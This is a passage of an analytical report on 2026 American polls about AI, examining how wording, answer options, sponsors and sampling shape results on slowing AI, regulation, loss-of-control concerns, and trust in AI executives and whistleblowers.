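Pew and Blue Rose let people answer "not sure", and about 15% did. Only 2% in those polls called the pace too slow, compared with 6% and 8% in the other two. The share who said "too fast" was about the same in both pairs of polls. People without an opinion seem to mostly say "about right" or even "too slow" when they have to pick an answer. But the polls are months apart, and Fox asked about the use of AI instead of its development, so this is only a guess.

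People who say AI is developing too fast do not necessarily support slowing or regulating it. They might think that government interference would do more harm, or that nobody can slow AI anyway. The question about pace also divides the parties more than some others do. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, but the two parties were about equally likely to want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults wanted this.

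### Slowing, pausing and stopping

The September polls asked about different degrees of restraint. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 55% said slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). CBS News summarized its own poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated was chosen by 30%, and slowing down by 47%. The other 23% chose one of the two remaining options or gave no opinion.

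On regulation, Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards, and Harvard CAPS/Harris polled voters about a bipartisan agency, as reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast |
| AP-NORC | How important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" |
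| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether developing AI safely or staying ahead of the rest of the world matters more | 73% safely, 23% ahead |
| Politico | A pause in AI development | 48% in favor |
| CBS News | What should happen to AI development | Slow it but not stop it |
| Quinnipiac | Which of four options for the pace of development comes closest to their view | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
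| Quinnipiac | Requiring independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris | Regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% in favor |

Quinnipiac's first two options add up to 77% support for at least a slowdown, well above the 55% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Much of that difference probably comes from people without an opinion. About a third of Reuters/Ipsos respondents weren't sure or didn't answer, and 81% of the rest called a slowdown good (55 of 68 percentage points). In both polls, supporters of a slowdown far outnumber opponents.

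The number of options helps explain why a pause can attract 48% when only 30% choose to stop. Someone who would most like AI companies to slow down may say yes to a pause if that is the only option offered, because it is closer to what they want than carrying on as before. If the list includes "slow down", they can choose that instead. Lists also tend to favor moderate answers, since many people without a firm view avoid whatever looks extreme, and stopping was the strictest choice on Quinnipiac's list.

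The "stop" option in Quinnipiac's question was also conditional. Respondents who expected evaluators to finish within months were choosing a short delay, while those who doubted that anyone could evaluate such systems were choosing something close to a permanent ban. A news report that 30% of Americans want to stop AI would combine the two groups.

### How the same voters gave a ban 63% and 21%

The AI Policy Institute, an American group that promotes safety rules for advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 2026. All of them chose between pairs of policies, and the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording. One option was a temporary ban, which would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than existing ones until more research had proved that they would be safe.

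In one question, the alternative to the ban was "no regulation", with users of AI bearing all responsibility for illegal activity. Respondents preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. In the next question, the alternative was "regulatory guardrails", which would require companies to take safety and security measures and to stop their models from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. Respondents preferred the guardrails by 66% to 21%, although the description of the ban had changed by only a few words.

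At least 42% of the voters (63 minus 21) therefore chose the ban in one question and not in the other. Their answers are consistent if they like guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least. A third question supports this reading, since voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the vote for the ban more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition.

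A journalist who saw only one of these questions could truthfully report that nearly two-thirds of voters want to ban more powerful AI, or that only a fifth do. Support for banning local data centers likewise fell from 57% when the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules to 38% when the alternative came with guardrails.

The institute's descriptions also favored guardrails. Respondents read that guardrails would prevent bioweapons and loss of control, but nothing about what they might cost or whether they would work. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very powerful model won't evade human control. Voters who knew this might have found the ban more attractive, and those who had read about compliance costs might have been less supportive of either policy.

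### Agreeing with a statement

The highest figures in the June survey came from three agree-or-disagree questions. The institute found that 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Support ranged from 55% to 71% when the institute described a proposal and gave arguments for and against it before asking whether people supported it.

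Acquiescence bias could explain part of this gap. Some people agree with a statement out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection, and others assume that whoever wrote it had a good reason. Pollsters can measure the effect by reading half of the sample the opposite statement. If 82% of one half agree that companies must first demonstrate control and 30% of the other half agree that they need not, at least 12% of people would probably agree with either version. The institute gave everyone the same version, so its results can't show how large the effect was.

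Acquiescence probably didn't create these majorities. Even if 20% of respondents would agree with anything, and all of them would oppose an off switch if they thought harder about it, agreement would still be 66%. But the content of the statements also matters, because an off switch sounds like basic prudence and respondents weren't told who would hold it or what might stop working when someone used it.

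The statement about Congress is also flawed because it combines two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. People who doubt the risk but would like Congress to look into it have no accurate answer. Most of them will probably agree, and then count as people who believe in the risk.

### A stated cost

Quinnipiac told respondents that independent safety standards might slow development, and 86% still supported them. This is only slightly below the 91% in the same poll who thought it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails. But 77% of the sample wanted companies to slow down or stop, so most respondents already wanted the slowdown that the question presented as a drawback. A harder test of the public's willingness to make sacrifices for safety would involve losing something respondents value,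 such as cheaper services or earlier access to a new medical treatment.

The AI Policy Institute's questions came a little closer to such a test, and support was lower. One asked about a formal safety review before companies release advanced models, and included the objection that this could create red tape, slow innovation and give officials too much control. Support was 65%, with 19% against. In a poll a week later by the firm Verasight, 89% of 1,690 adults supported independent review before deployment, according to *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

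Objections can't account for the whole 24-point gap, because Verasight's published results include no undecided respondents. Leaving out the institute's undecided respondents too raises its figure to 77% (65 out of 84), which closes about half of the gap. The rest may come from the objections, from the difference between voters and all adults, or from who would do the reviewing. Verasight specified an independent third party, whereas the institute mentioned White House officials and an executive order.

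### A mention of China

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that China would take the lead, as President Trump has. Some pollsters include a version of this argument in their questions. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to developing AI, and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Reuters/Ipsos mentioned "the rest of the world" instead of China and found nearly the same split, 73% to 23%.

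These results suggest that mentioning China is not enough to turn most people against caution. But the words "careful" and "safely and responsibly" in these questions don't imply that the United States would lose its lead, so someone who expects careful development to succeed can choose it without giving anything up. I would expect fewer people to say yes to a question that asked whether to slow down even if China overtook the United States.

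One of the AI Policy Institute's questions, about working with other countries on shared safety standards, included opponents' argument that this could slow progress while adversaries like China continue without restrictions. Support was 55%, the lowest for any of the survey's safety measures, and 49% among Republicans. In a question that presented China as a threat, 72% of Republicans supported export controls. The two proposals differ in other ways, and the first question also included a warning about foreign influence over American companies. Even so, it seems that mentioning China can raise or lower support, depending on whether it is used to argue for or against a proposal.

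Older voters' answers to Fox's questions could support the same conclusion. In the poll that mentioned China, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to favor rapid development, but in a slightly later poll about pace, they were more likely to say that AI was moving too fast. The AP-NORC results count against this explanation, because that poll's question did not mention China, yet people under 30 were more worried about AI's speed than those over 60.

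### Warnings before the question

A question's preamble informs respondents, but it can also hint at which answer the pollster expects. In spring 2023, YouGov asked Americans about the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Depending on the question's wording, 58–61% supported a pause and 19–23% opposed it. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, repeated the question that April with 2,444 adults. One of YouGov's versions had mentioned more than 1,000 signatories, so Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed and added that others disagreed. Support fell to 51%, with 25% opposed.

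Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording may explain the difference. That is plausible, but one version of YouGov's question included a short statement of opposition, and 60% of respondents were still in favor. The two organizations also recruited respondents differently, so the effect of the preamble may be smaller than the seven to ten points between their results.

Some preambles influence answers much more strongly. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) told people that an AI executive had said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, then asked how this made them feel about AI. Fear or harm came up in 48% of the answers. The question measures reactions to that warning, but it is of little use for finding out what people thought before they heard it.

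Pollsters can give a more balanced description of AI's dangers. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents about AI's benefits before its risks and described some concerns as "long term or hypothetical".

An earlier question can have the same effect as a preamble. The campaign group Demand Progress (2025) published a survey in which 76% of adults said that AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. The question listed just before that one was whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, such as to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. People who have just thought about blackmail and nuclear weapons will find it hard to oppose a safety requirement. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If that question came before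 the one about slowing down, the other 31% had also heard of those calls before answering.

### Who would write the rules

Almost everyone wants some rules for AI, but support drops when pollsters specify who should write them. In a Gallup survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. Only 54% said the government should create them, and 53% said companies should work together on a shared set, so respondents could evidently choose both. When the AI Policy Institute made voters pick one, 62% chose government-led standards and 24% chose company-led ones.

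The 74% in the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll is higher than either figure for government, and the word "bipartisan" may have helped. Few people object to bipartisanship, and the word suggests that the other party won't control the agency. An ordinary agency under the sitting president would probably get less support, at least from voters who dislike that president. In the Fox News poll from early 2026, 63% lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Most people still seem to want it to do more, since 74% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) in March that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

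Poll results can differ widely even when the wording hardly changes. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55% favored and 41% opposed a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and found 70% in favor and 21% opposed. The surveys used different kinds of samples, and AI had been in the news a great deal in between, so the 15-point gap in support is weak evidence that either pollster slanted the question.

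### Who paid for the poll

A sponsor can influence a poll without falsifying anything. It can choose which questions to ask and how to describe the alternatives, and it can publish only the results that help its cause. Readers can check the questions and their wording in the topline, but they can't see polls the sponsor decided not to release.

In September, Semafor published the results of a poll for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that voters of both parties wanted the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, to decide the future of AI. If those were the only two choices, the question left out Congress, regulators, the courts and scientists, and paired an option that flatters respondents with one that hardly anyone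 would defend. The result is weak evidence of which institution people would trust with the decision.

Yet only half of the 1,502 registered voters in the same poll thought AI was moving too fast, a smaller share than in any of the polls by news organizations and research centers described above. AI also came last among 13 issues that voters cared about. Neither result helps an organization that campaigns on AI, so this sponsor does not seem to have biased every result in its own favor.

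Just before the midterm elections, Tech.co covered a survey in which 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The survey came from Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, and Mousicos presents it as the firm's own work, not a client's. But the firm has a connection to campaigners on the subject, because the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, published an earlier Bryson Gillette survey.

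For the 2026 survey, the firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, "including scientific research, strategy, and persuasion". That definition is reasonable, but strategy and persuasion bring to mind a machine that outwits people, and the definition leaves out possible benefits such as curing diseases. The 58% compares with the 82% who told the AI Policy Institute that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. People who would welcome superintelligence could also agree with the institute's statement, provided they wanted it to be safe.

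The earlier survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), polled 2,000 adults. Nearly three-quarters favored slow and heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds favored an immediate pause. At least a third must have favored both, even though development can't be slow and paused at the same time. People can easily endorse incompatible policies if a poll doesn't make them choose, and campaigners can then quote whichever figure is more useful.

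The AI Policy Institute is also an interested party. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about an urgent need. To its credit, the institute published the full wording of its June questions, along with the poor result for a ban. But its written report is less accurate than its tables. The report says the central questions presented regulation alongside the counterargument, but the ones comparing guardrails with a ban or no regulation contain no argument against guardrails. It also calls partisan differences negligible and says the widest was 11 points, on export controls, but in the tables, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferred a ban to no regulation, a gap of 17 points.

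### The rival polls on California's SB 1047

In 2024 two interested parties polled Californians about the same bill and got opposite results. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm from AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The AI Policy Institute told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they had not taken appropriate precautions. In the institute's July poll, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it. In its late August poll, 70% supported it and 13% opposed it.

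The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that it would create a new state agency to determine how companies could develop AI models. The Chamber also said that small startups could be fined tens of millions of dollars if they did not carry out orders from state bureaucrats, and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. 28% of respondents supported the bill, 46% opposed it, and 26% were neutral.

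Most respondents probably knew little about SB 1047 beyond what the pollster had just told them. They were in effect judging two different bills, one about preventing catastrophes and one about bureaucrats fining small companies. The institute's description was closer to the bill's text. The Chamber's was misleading about startups, because very few small companies can spend $100 million training one model. But the institute's wording, which included "safety tests" and "catastrophic harm", was not neutral either, and 70% support for it did not mean 70% of Californians had a settled opinion of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

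### Whether the support is shallow

Critics say that support for AI rules is broad but weak, and the SB 1047 polls are good evidence for this view. A majority that disappears when pollsters mention fines and lost jobs is unlikely to survive a political campaign in which opponents mention them repeatedly. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that polls on such an unfamiliar and complicated topic might be collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers people give only because someone asked. Jain found that few voters name AI among their main concerns, which also suggests that many haven't thought much about it.

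Supporters of regulation reply that pollsters with no stake in the matter keep getting the same results. Pew, AP-NORC, Fox News and Reuters/Ipsos do not campaign for AI safety, and they use different samples and wording. In each of their polls, people who want AI to slow down or think it is moving too fast outnumber those on the other side by at least four to one. This is strong evidence that sponsors did not create the public's unease. Slanted wording can't easily explain it either, since a question with "too fast", "about right" and "too slow" as answers hardly favors one side.

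But agreement between pollsters shows only that people answer similar questions the same way. It doesn't show that they would keep their views after hearing objections, which almost none of these polls included. The few that did still found more support than opposition, apart from the Chamber's, which gave respondents little except objections. Support for slower development and some form of mandatory safety checks therefore seems real, but support for any particular measure is much less certain. This is especially true of a ban, which lost two-thirds of its supporters when voters could choose guardrails instead.

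## Whether the public believes developers and whistleblowers

Several of the ideas in the September polls, including a slowdown and outside checks on safety, came from the leaders of AI companies, whom most Americans distrust. In a Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, 45% of adults had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot.

In the same sample, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Since 74% distrusted the leaders, at least 47% of adults (73 + 74 − 100) must hold both views. That is nearly two-thirds of those concerned, and their concern can't be due simply to trust in the executives who warned them.

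### What "trust" covers

Quinnipiac asked about the leaders in general, and YouGov asked an equally broad question in November, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026). Respondents may think of honesty, competence, or how the companies treat workers and customers. Someone could believe that executives tell the truth about the danger and still have good reason to distrust them for cutting corners.

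In response to a more specific Reuters/Ipsos question, 73% of adults expressed worry that AI companies were doing too little to keep their technology from seriously harming society (International Business Times, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*, 2026). This complaint about the companies' conduct makes little sense unless AI can do serious harm. Respondents who made it were therefore agreeing with at least part of the companies' own warnings, although some may have been thinking of fraud or lost jobs rather than the end of humanity.

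Young adults seem even less trusting. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) describes a survey by CNBC and Generation Lab of Americans aged 18 to 34. More than three in four didn't trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and roughly 70% distrusted Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. The article appeared on August 29, so the respondents answered before Amodei's September essay came out.

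Young people may distrust Amodei more because many of them do not know who he is, rather than because he talks so much about danger. In a survey by Caltech's Linde Center for Science, Society, and Policy, 47% of registered voters had heard of Anthropic, compared with 74% for OpenAI and at least 92% for Meta. If young adults are similar to those voters, many of the three in four who did not trust Amodei were unfamiliar with him, and their answers are weak evidence of how they view his warnings.

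Results look quite different when a pollster offers "no opinion" as an answer. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published a Morning Consult poll in which 44% of respondents had no opinion of Altman and 18% had none of Zuckerberg. Overall, 30% viewed Altman unfavorably and 49% viewed Zuckerberg unfavorably. Among people who had an opinion, the figures were 53% and 60%, so most of the gap between the two men came from how well people knew them.

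Amodei has called the industry's problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back to decades of skepticism toward big institutions. That would help explain why so many people distrust executives they could hardly name. The explanation is also convenient for an executive because it puts most of the blame outside the industry. People also have grievances against AI companies specifically. Local opposition blocked or delayed $130 billion worth of data center projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to The News International.

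### The "marketing stunt" question

Politico's poll came closer to measuring whether people believe the warnings. Landymore reports that 26% thought AI leaders' warnings about existential risk were a marketing stunt. Landymore calls these skeptics a "loud minority" and concludes that the public mostly believes the leaders.

I don't think that conclusion follows. Landymore doesn't give the exact question or the other answers, and the remaining 74% may include many people who had no opinion or who saw mixed motives. Others may think the leaders are sincere but wrong.

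In June, Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Of the respondents, 43% said the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% said they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% weren't sure. Less than half said the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, but that was almost five times as many as said they were mainly meant to protect the public.

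The gap between 26% and 43% could mean that people are more suspicious of the companies' proposed rules than of their warnings. That would be reasonable, because a company has a stake in rules it helps write, while warning customers that its product might kill them seems likely to hurt its business. But the summer's incidents became public between the two polls and may have made the warnings more believable, and the polls probably offered different answer options.

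The 26% figure also doesn't measure how many people dismiss the danger. In Politico's poll, 22% saw a very small risk or none. The two groups could overlap almost entirely or hardly at all. Someone can regard the warnings as marketing and still think the risk is real, since marketing claims are sometimes true.

### Distrusting the speaker and believing the warning

Psychologists who study persuasion usually divide a speaker's credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. People can consider AI executives experts without trusting them. Those who distrust executives can discount a claim that AI will cure cancer, because the speaker profits if they believe it. They can still take an admission of danger more seriously, because it seems to go against the speaker's interest.

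Distrust can also increase fear. Amodei and Altman say AI could do catastrophic harm, and their companies keep building it. If they are right, everyone's safety depends partly on them, and a person who considers them reckless has more to fear than one who considers them careful. Coxon's resignation statement described both a grave danger and companies that were handling it irresponsibly.

Bryson Gillette's autumn 2025 survey fits this explanation. Its questions were about "expert-level" AI, meaning systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Most adults (56%) thought that companies should never develop such systems, or should do so only after confirming that people can control them and make them safe. This cautious group was the most likely to trust nobody for guidance on AI safety. Distrust may have made its members cautious, or a general suspicion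 of technology may explain both attitudes.

Many people may also have formed their fears independently of executives, either in response to the summer's incidents or long before them. These explanations are compatible, and the trust polls don't distinguish between them because pollsters didn't ask concerned people where their concern came from.

### Warnings against the speaker's interest

One argument holds that a warning deserves more belief if it costs the speaker something. The reasoning can be made exact with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. A listener estimates how likely the speaker would be to give the warning if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and

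odds after the warning = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's AI is seriously dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. An employee then resigns in protest, giving up a lot of money. The listener thinks there was a 10% chance of such a resignation if the danger is real and a 1% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds rise to 2.5 and the probability to about 71% (2.5 divided by 3.5).

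Suppose the warning comes from the company's chief executive instead. The listener thinks the executive would give it with 90% probability if the danger is real and with 60% probability if it isn't, because talk of powerful AI attracts investors. The first probability is only 1.5 times the second, so the listener's estimate that the danger is real rises from 20% to about 27%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a listener can give a warning little weight without accusing the executive of lying, because a warning is weak evidence if the speaker would probably have given it even if the danger weren't real.

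In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company, which backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Coxon also gave up equity to leave Anthropic.

Sacrifices like these are strong evidence that the speaker is sincere but weaker evidence that the speaker is right, since people also give up money for mistaken beliefs. The employee in the example was ten times as likely to resign if the danger was real, which assumes the employee can tell real dangers from imagined ones. If researchers at AI companies mostly persuade each other, some will resign whether or not the danger exists, and that ratio of ten falls toward 1.

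### Warnings that serve the speaker

Warnings from company heads are harder to judge than warnings from employees who leave. A slowdown would cost company heads revenue, and talk of catastrophe can attract regulators and lawsuits, but it may also help sell their products. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. A business customer may conclude that a technology powerful enough to end the world can also handle routine work such as accounting.

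The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry itself. This is too strong, because people outside the companies have warned of this for years. Ball could still be right that the industry has done more than anyone to make the idea familiar.

Some people also suspect that warnings invite rules that established companies can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. Chamath Palihapitiya made a similar criticism of Amodei over open-source AI.

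The polls offer some evidence on both suspicions. Politico's 26% is relevant to the suspicion of a sales pitch, and Verasight's 43% to the one about competitors, because those respondents chose an answer that mentioned shaping regulations to favor established firms. Another 15% saw company self-interest and the public interest as equal motives, so 58% thought self-interest was at least as strong a motive as the public interest. But Verasight asked about rules, not warnings, so this doesn't mean that 58% think the danger is exaggerated.

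Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse leads people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while technology executives get very rich. This criticism would hold even if every executive were sincere, but public opinion gives it only limited support. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October, a majority of Americans were concerned about every harm on a list that ranged from cyberattacks to higher energy costs. When respondents chose their top two concerns, 44% picked safety and security, a category that combined threats to humanity with scams and cyberattacks. The economy and the effects on society each got 35%. The public doesn't seem to be ignoring other harms, though politicians and journalists might be.

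Evidence that developers earn trust by acting against their own interests is harder to find. The nearest thing to a test came in early 2026, when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in a dispute over limits on the use of its AI. Anthropic refused to give in, and the government blacklisted it. In a May poll by Slingshot Strategies, people across party lines praised the refusal. Yet by late August, more than three in four young adults said they didn't trust Anthropic's chief executive. Some may never have heard of the dispute, and others may have admired the decision without changing their minds about the person who made it.

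ITIF, a technology policy think tank, commissioned a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults in February, during that dispute. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports the result, which doesn't necessarily show greater trust in companies. People can support letting a company restrict its own product without trusting it, but they would need to trust it to accept its claim that no restrictions are necessary.

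### Whom people trust instead

Navigator Research asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside the government and the industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%. AI companies and an international organization each got 21%, and 17% of people trusted none of the options.

The experts lead partly because of how the survey described them. "Independent experts" sounds better than any named organization, and respondents could imagine whomever they liked. Real experts on advanced AI often work for the companies or depend on them for access, as METR did when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Some people might trust these experts less if they knew about these ties.

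The Bryson Gillette survey was a little more specific and got a similar result. University researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, while one in five adults trusted nobody. Trust also varied with people's knowledge of what AI can already do, which the survey tested with a quiz. The people with the lowest scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers, while 26% of those with the highest scores trusted nobody.

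In an August survey of 1,000 adults by Just Capital, an organization that studies what the public expects of companies, 29% of daily AI users wanted an industry coalition to oversee AI, compared with 18% of all adults. Daily users may trust the companies because they like the products. People who already trust the companies may also be more willing to use AI every day.

In a poll Balara reported in December 2025, a total of 61% of voters wanted state governments (26%), Congress (24%) or the president (11%) to oversee AI. The technology industry drew 28%, more than any other single option, but the poll had divided government into three.

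| Poll | Date | What people chose | Share choosing the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balara (Fox News) | December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | 28% |
| Verasight | June 2026 | Who should have the final say when companies and the government disagree about safety | 16% |
| Just Capital | August 2026 | Who should oversee AI | 18% for an industry coalition, 11% for industry leaders overseen by Congress |
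| Navigator Research | October 2026 | The three entities they most trust to regulate AI | 21% |

These shares are close to the 24% who told Quinnipiac that they had at least some trust in AI companies' leaders. The industry's core support apparently lies between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the public. Many others have no firm view. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

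### Polls about whistleblowers

Very little evidence exists on how the public sees AI whistleblowers. No pollster appears to have published results on whether Americans had heard of Coxon's resignation, believed the warning, or trust insiders more than executives.

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asks why Coxon's posts spread so much further than similar earlier warnings. Many Americans may still have missed them. In the May poll by Slingshot Strategies, 13% said they hadn't heard about a different AI story, that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The true share was probably higher, because these people volunteered this in response to an open-ended question that didn't ask whether they knew about the incident.

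Low trust in executives doesn't imply high trust in the people who resign from their companies. Some people may believe Coxon precisely because he turned against companies they dislike. Others may distrust him because he helped build the technology and earned a good living from it, or may even suspect that his resignation was part of the marketing. Bryson Gillette's survey can't show how people judge those who resign, because it put company executives and engineers in a single category. Coxon would have belonged in that category until September 8, and it's unclear where respondents would have placed him afterward.

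Polling on legal protection for whistleblowers is slightly better, but it isn't about AI. Smulison's *NWC Launches Congressional Survey on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites a Marist poll of likely voters that the news site Whistleblower Network News commissioned. It found that 86% supported stronger legal protections for federal whistleblowers, 81% said that stronger laws to protect employees who report corporate fraud should be a priority for Congress, and 44% would be more inclined to support a candidate who backed stronger protections. The National Whistleblower Center, which published Smulison's article, helped draft the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill to protect workers who report wrongdoing related to AI. It therefore has an interest in presenting these figures as support for the bill.

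Some of that support would probably carry over to AI workers, since few people want employers to punish honest employees. But it might well be lower than 81%, because fraud is illegal and most people already agree that it is wrong, whereas much of what worried the signers of the "Right to Warn" letter broke no law. Pollsters could test this by asking whether a company should be allowed to punish an employee who publicly warns about something dangerous but lawful, and whether the answer changes if the employee reveals trade secrets.

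Even strong support for protecting whistleblowers wouldn't show that people believe them, because a person can think that Coxon was wrong about AI and still oppose retaliation against anyone who speaks up. It is especially hard to know whom to believe when the two sides give different accounts. In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch she considered risky, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. Outsiders have almost no way to find out who is right, so their opinion is likely to depend on what they already thought of OpenAI.

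## Polls repeated before and after the warnings

Pollsters can tell whether the warnings changed anyone's mind only by asking the same question in the same words before and after them. Few did, and their results conflict. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives had barely moved since March. Navigator Research, which polls for progressive groups, found that more people wanted regulation than in December 2025, and YouGov reported in late September that concerns were "rising quickly". UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that the share who say President Trump has handled AI poorly had also risen since March.

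| Poll | What people judged | Before | After | Change (points) | Margin for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 55%, March 19–23, 2026 (1,397 adults) | 53%, published September 30 | −2 | 4.7 |
| Navigator Research | They want more regulation of AI | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, early October 2026 | +6 | 5.5 |
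| Navigator Research | AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress | 11%, August 2026 | 21%, early October 2026 | +10 | 4.1 |
| UMass Poll | Trump has handled AI poorly | 50%, March 2026 | 57%, published September 14 (1,000 people) | +7 | 5.6 |

The margins allow for weighting. They are based on the assumption that Quinnipiac and UMass each polled about the same number of people both times, and that Navigator polled 1,000 each time, roughly its usual number.

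### Testing a change

Suppose a pollster questions 1,000 people twice, and support for regulation rises from 60% to 66%, as it did in Navigator's polls. The margin for the change combines the sampling errors of both polls:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and n₁ are the share and the number of respondents in the first poll, and p₂ and n₂ are the corresponding figures for the second. The first term is 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000, or 0.00024, and the second is 0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000, or about 0.000224. The square root of their sum is about 0.0215, and 1.96 times that is 4.2 percentage points. A rise of six points is larger than that, so chance alone would rarely produce it.

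This calculation understates the margin of error for real polls because it ignores weighting. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys on AI, the design effect was 1.67, which means that weighting raised the variance by two-thirds. This multiplies the margin by the square root of 1.67, or about 1.29. If Navigator's polls had a similar design effect, the margin for the change would be about 5.5 points, slightly less than the rise.

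Quinnipiac's margin of error of 3.3 points for its March poll includes the design effect. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin of error for the change is 3.3 times the square root of 2, or 4.7 points, so a two-point fall could easily be chance. The share who expected more good than harm was 34% in both polls.

A fall of two points, with a margin of error of 4.7 points, is consistent with anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. The warnings could have made a small number of people more pessimistic without Quinnipiac detecting it, but a large shift on this question is unlikely.

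Passing the test doesn't prove that a change is real, either. About one in twenty questions will pass by luck even if nobody has changed their mind, and pollsters repeat dozens. In the Annenberg surveys, the share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% in February and March (1,330 people) to 16% in June and July (1,320 people). The drop exceeds the margin of about 3.9 points. But Quinnipiac had found that AI use rose steeply in the year to March, so a drop in daily use seems doubtful. A difference between the two samples could have caused the apparent drop.

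### Changes in who answers and how

The formula assumes that both polls sample the same population, but the Economist/YouGov polls switched from adult citizens to registered voters between the last poll in this group before Coxon's resignation and the first one after it. YouGov (2026) questioned 1,559 adult citizens on July 25–27, and The Economist/YouGov questioned 1,592 on August 28–31. The later samples were 1,461 registered voters on September 11–14 and 1,401 on September 18–21.

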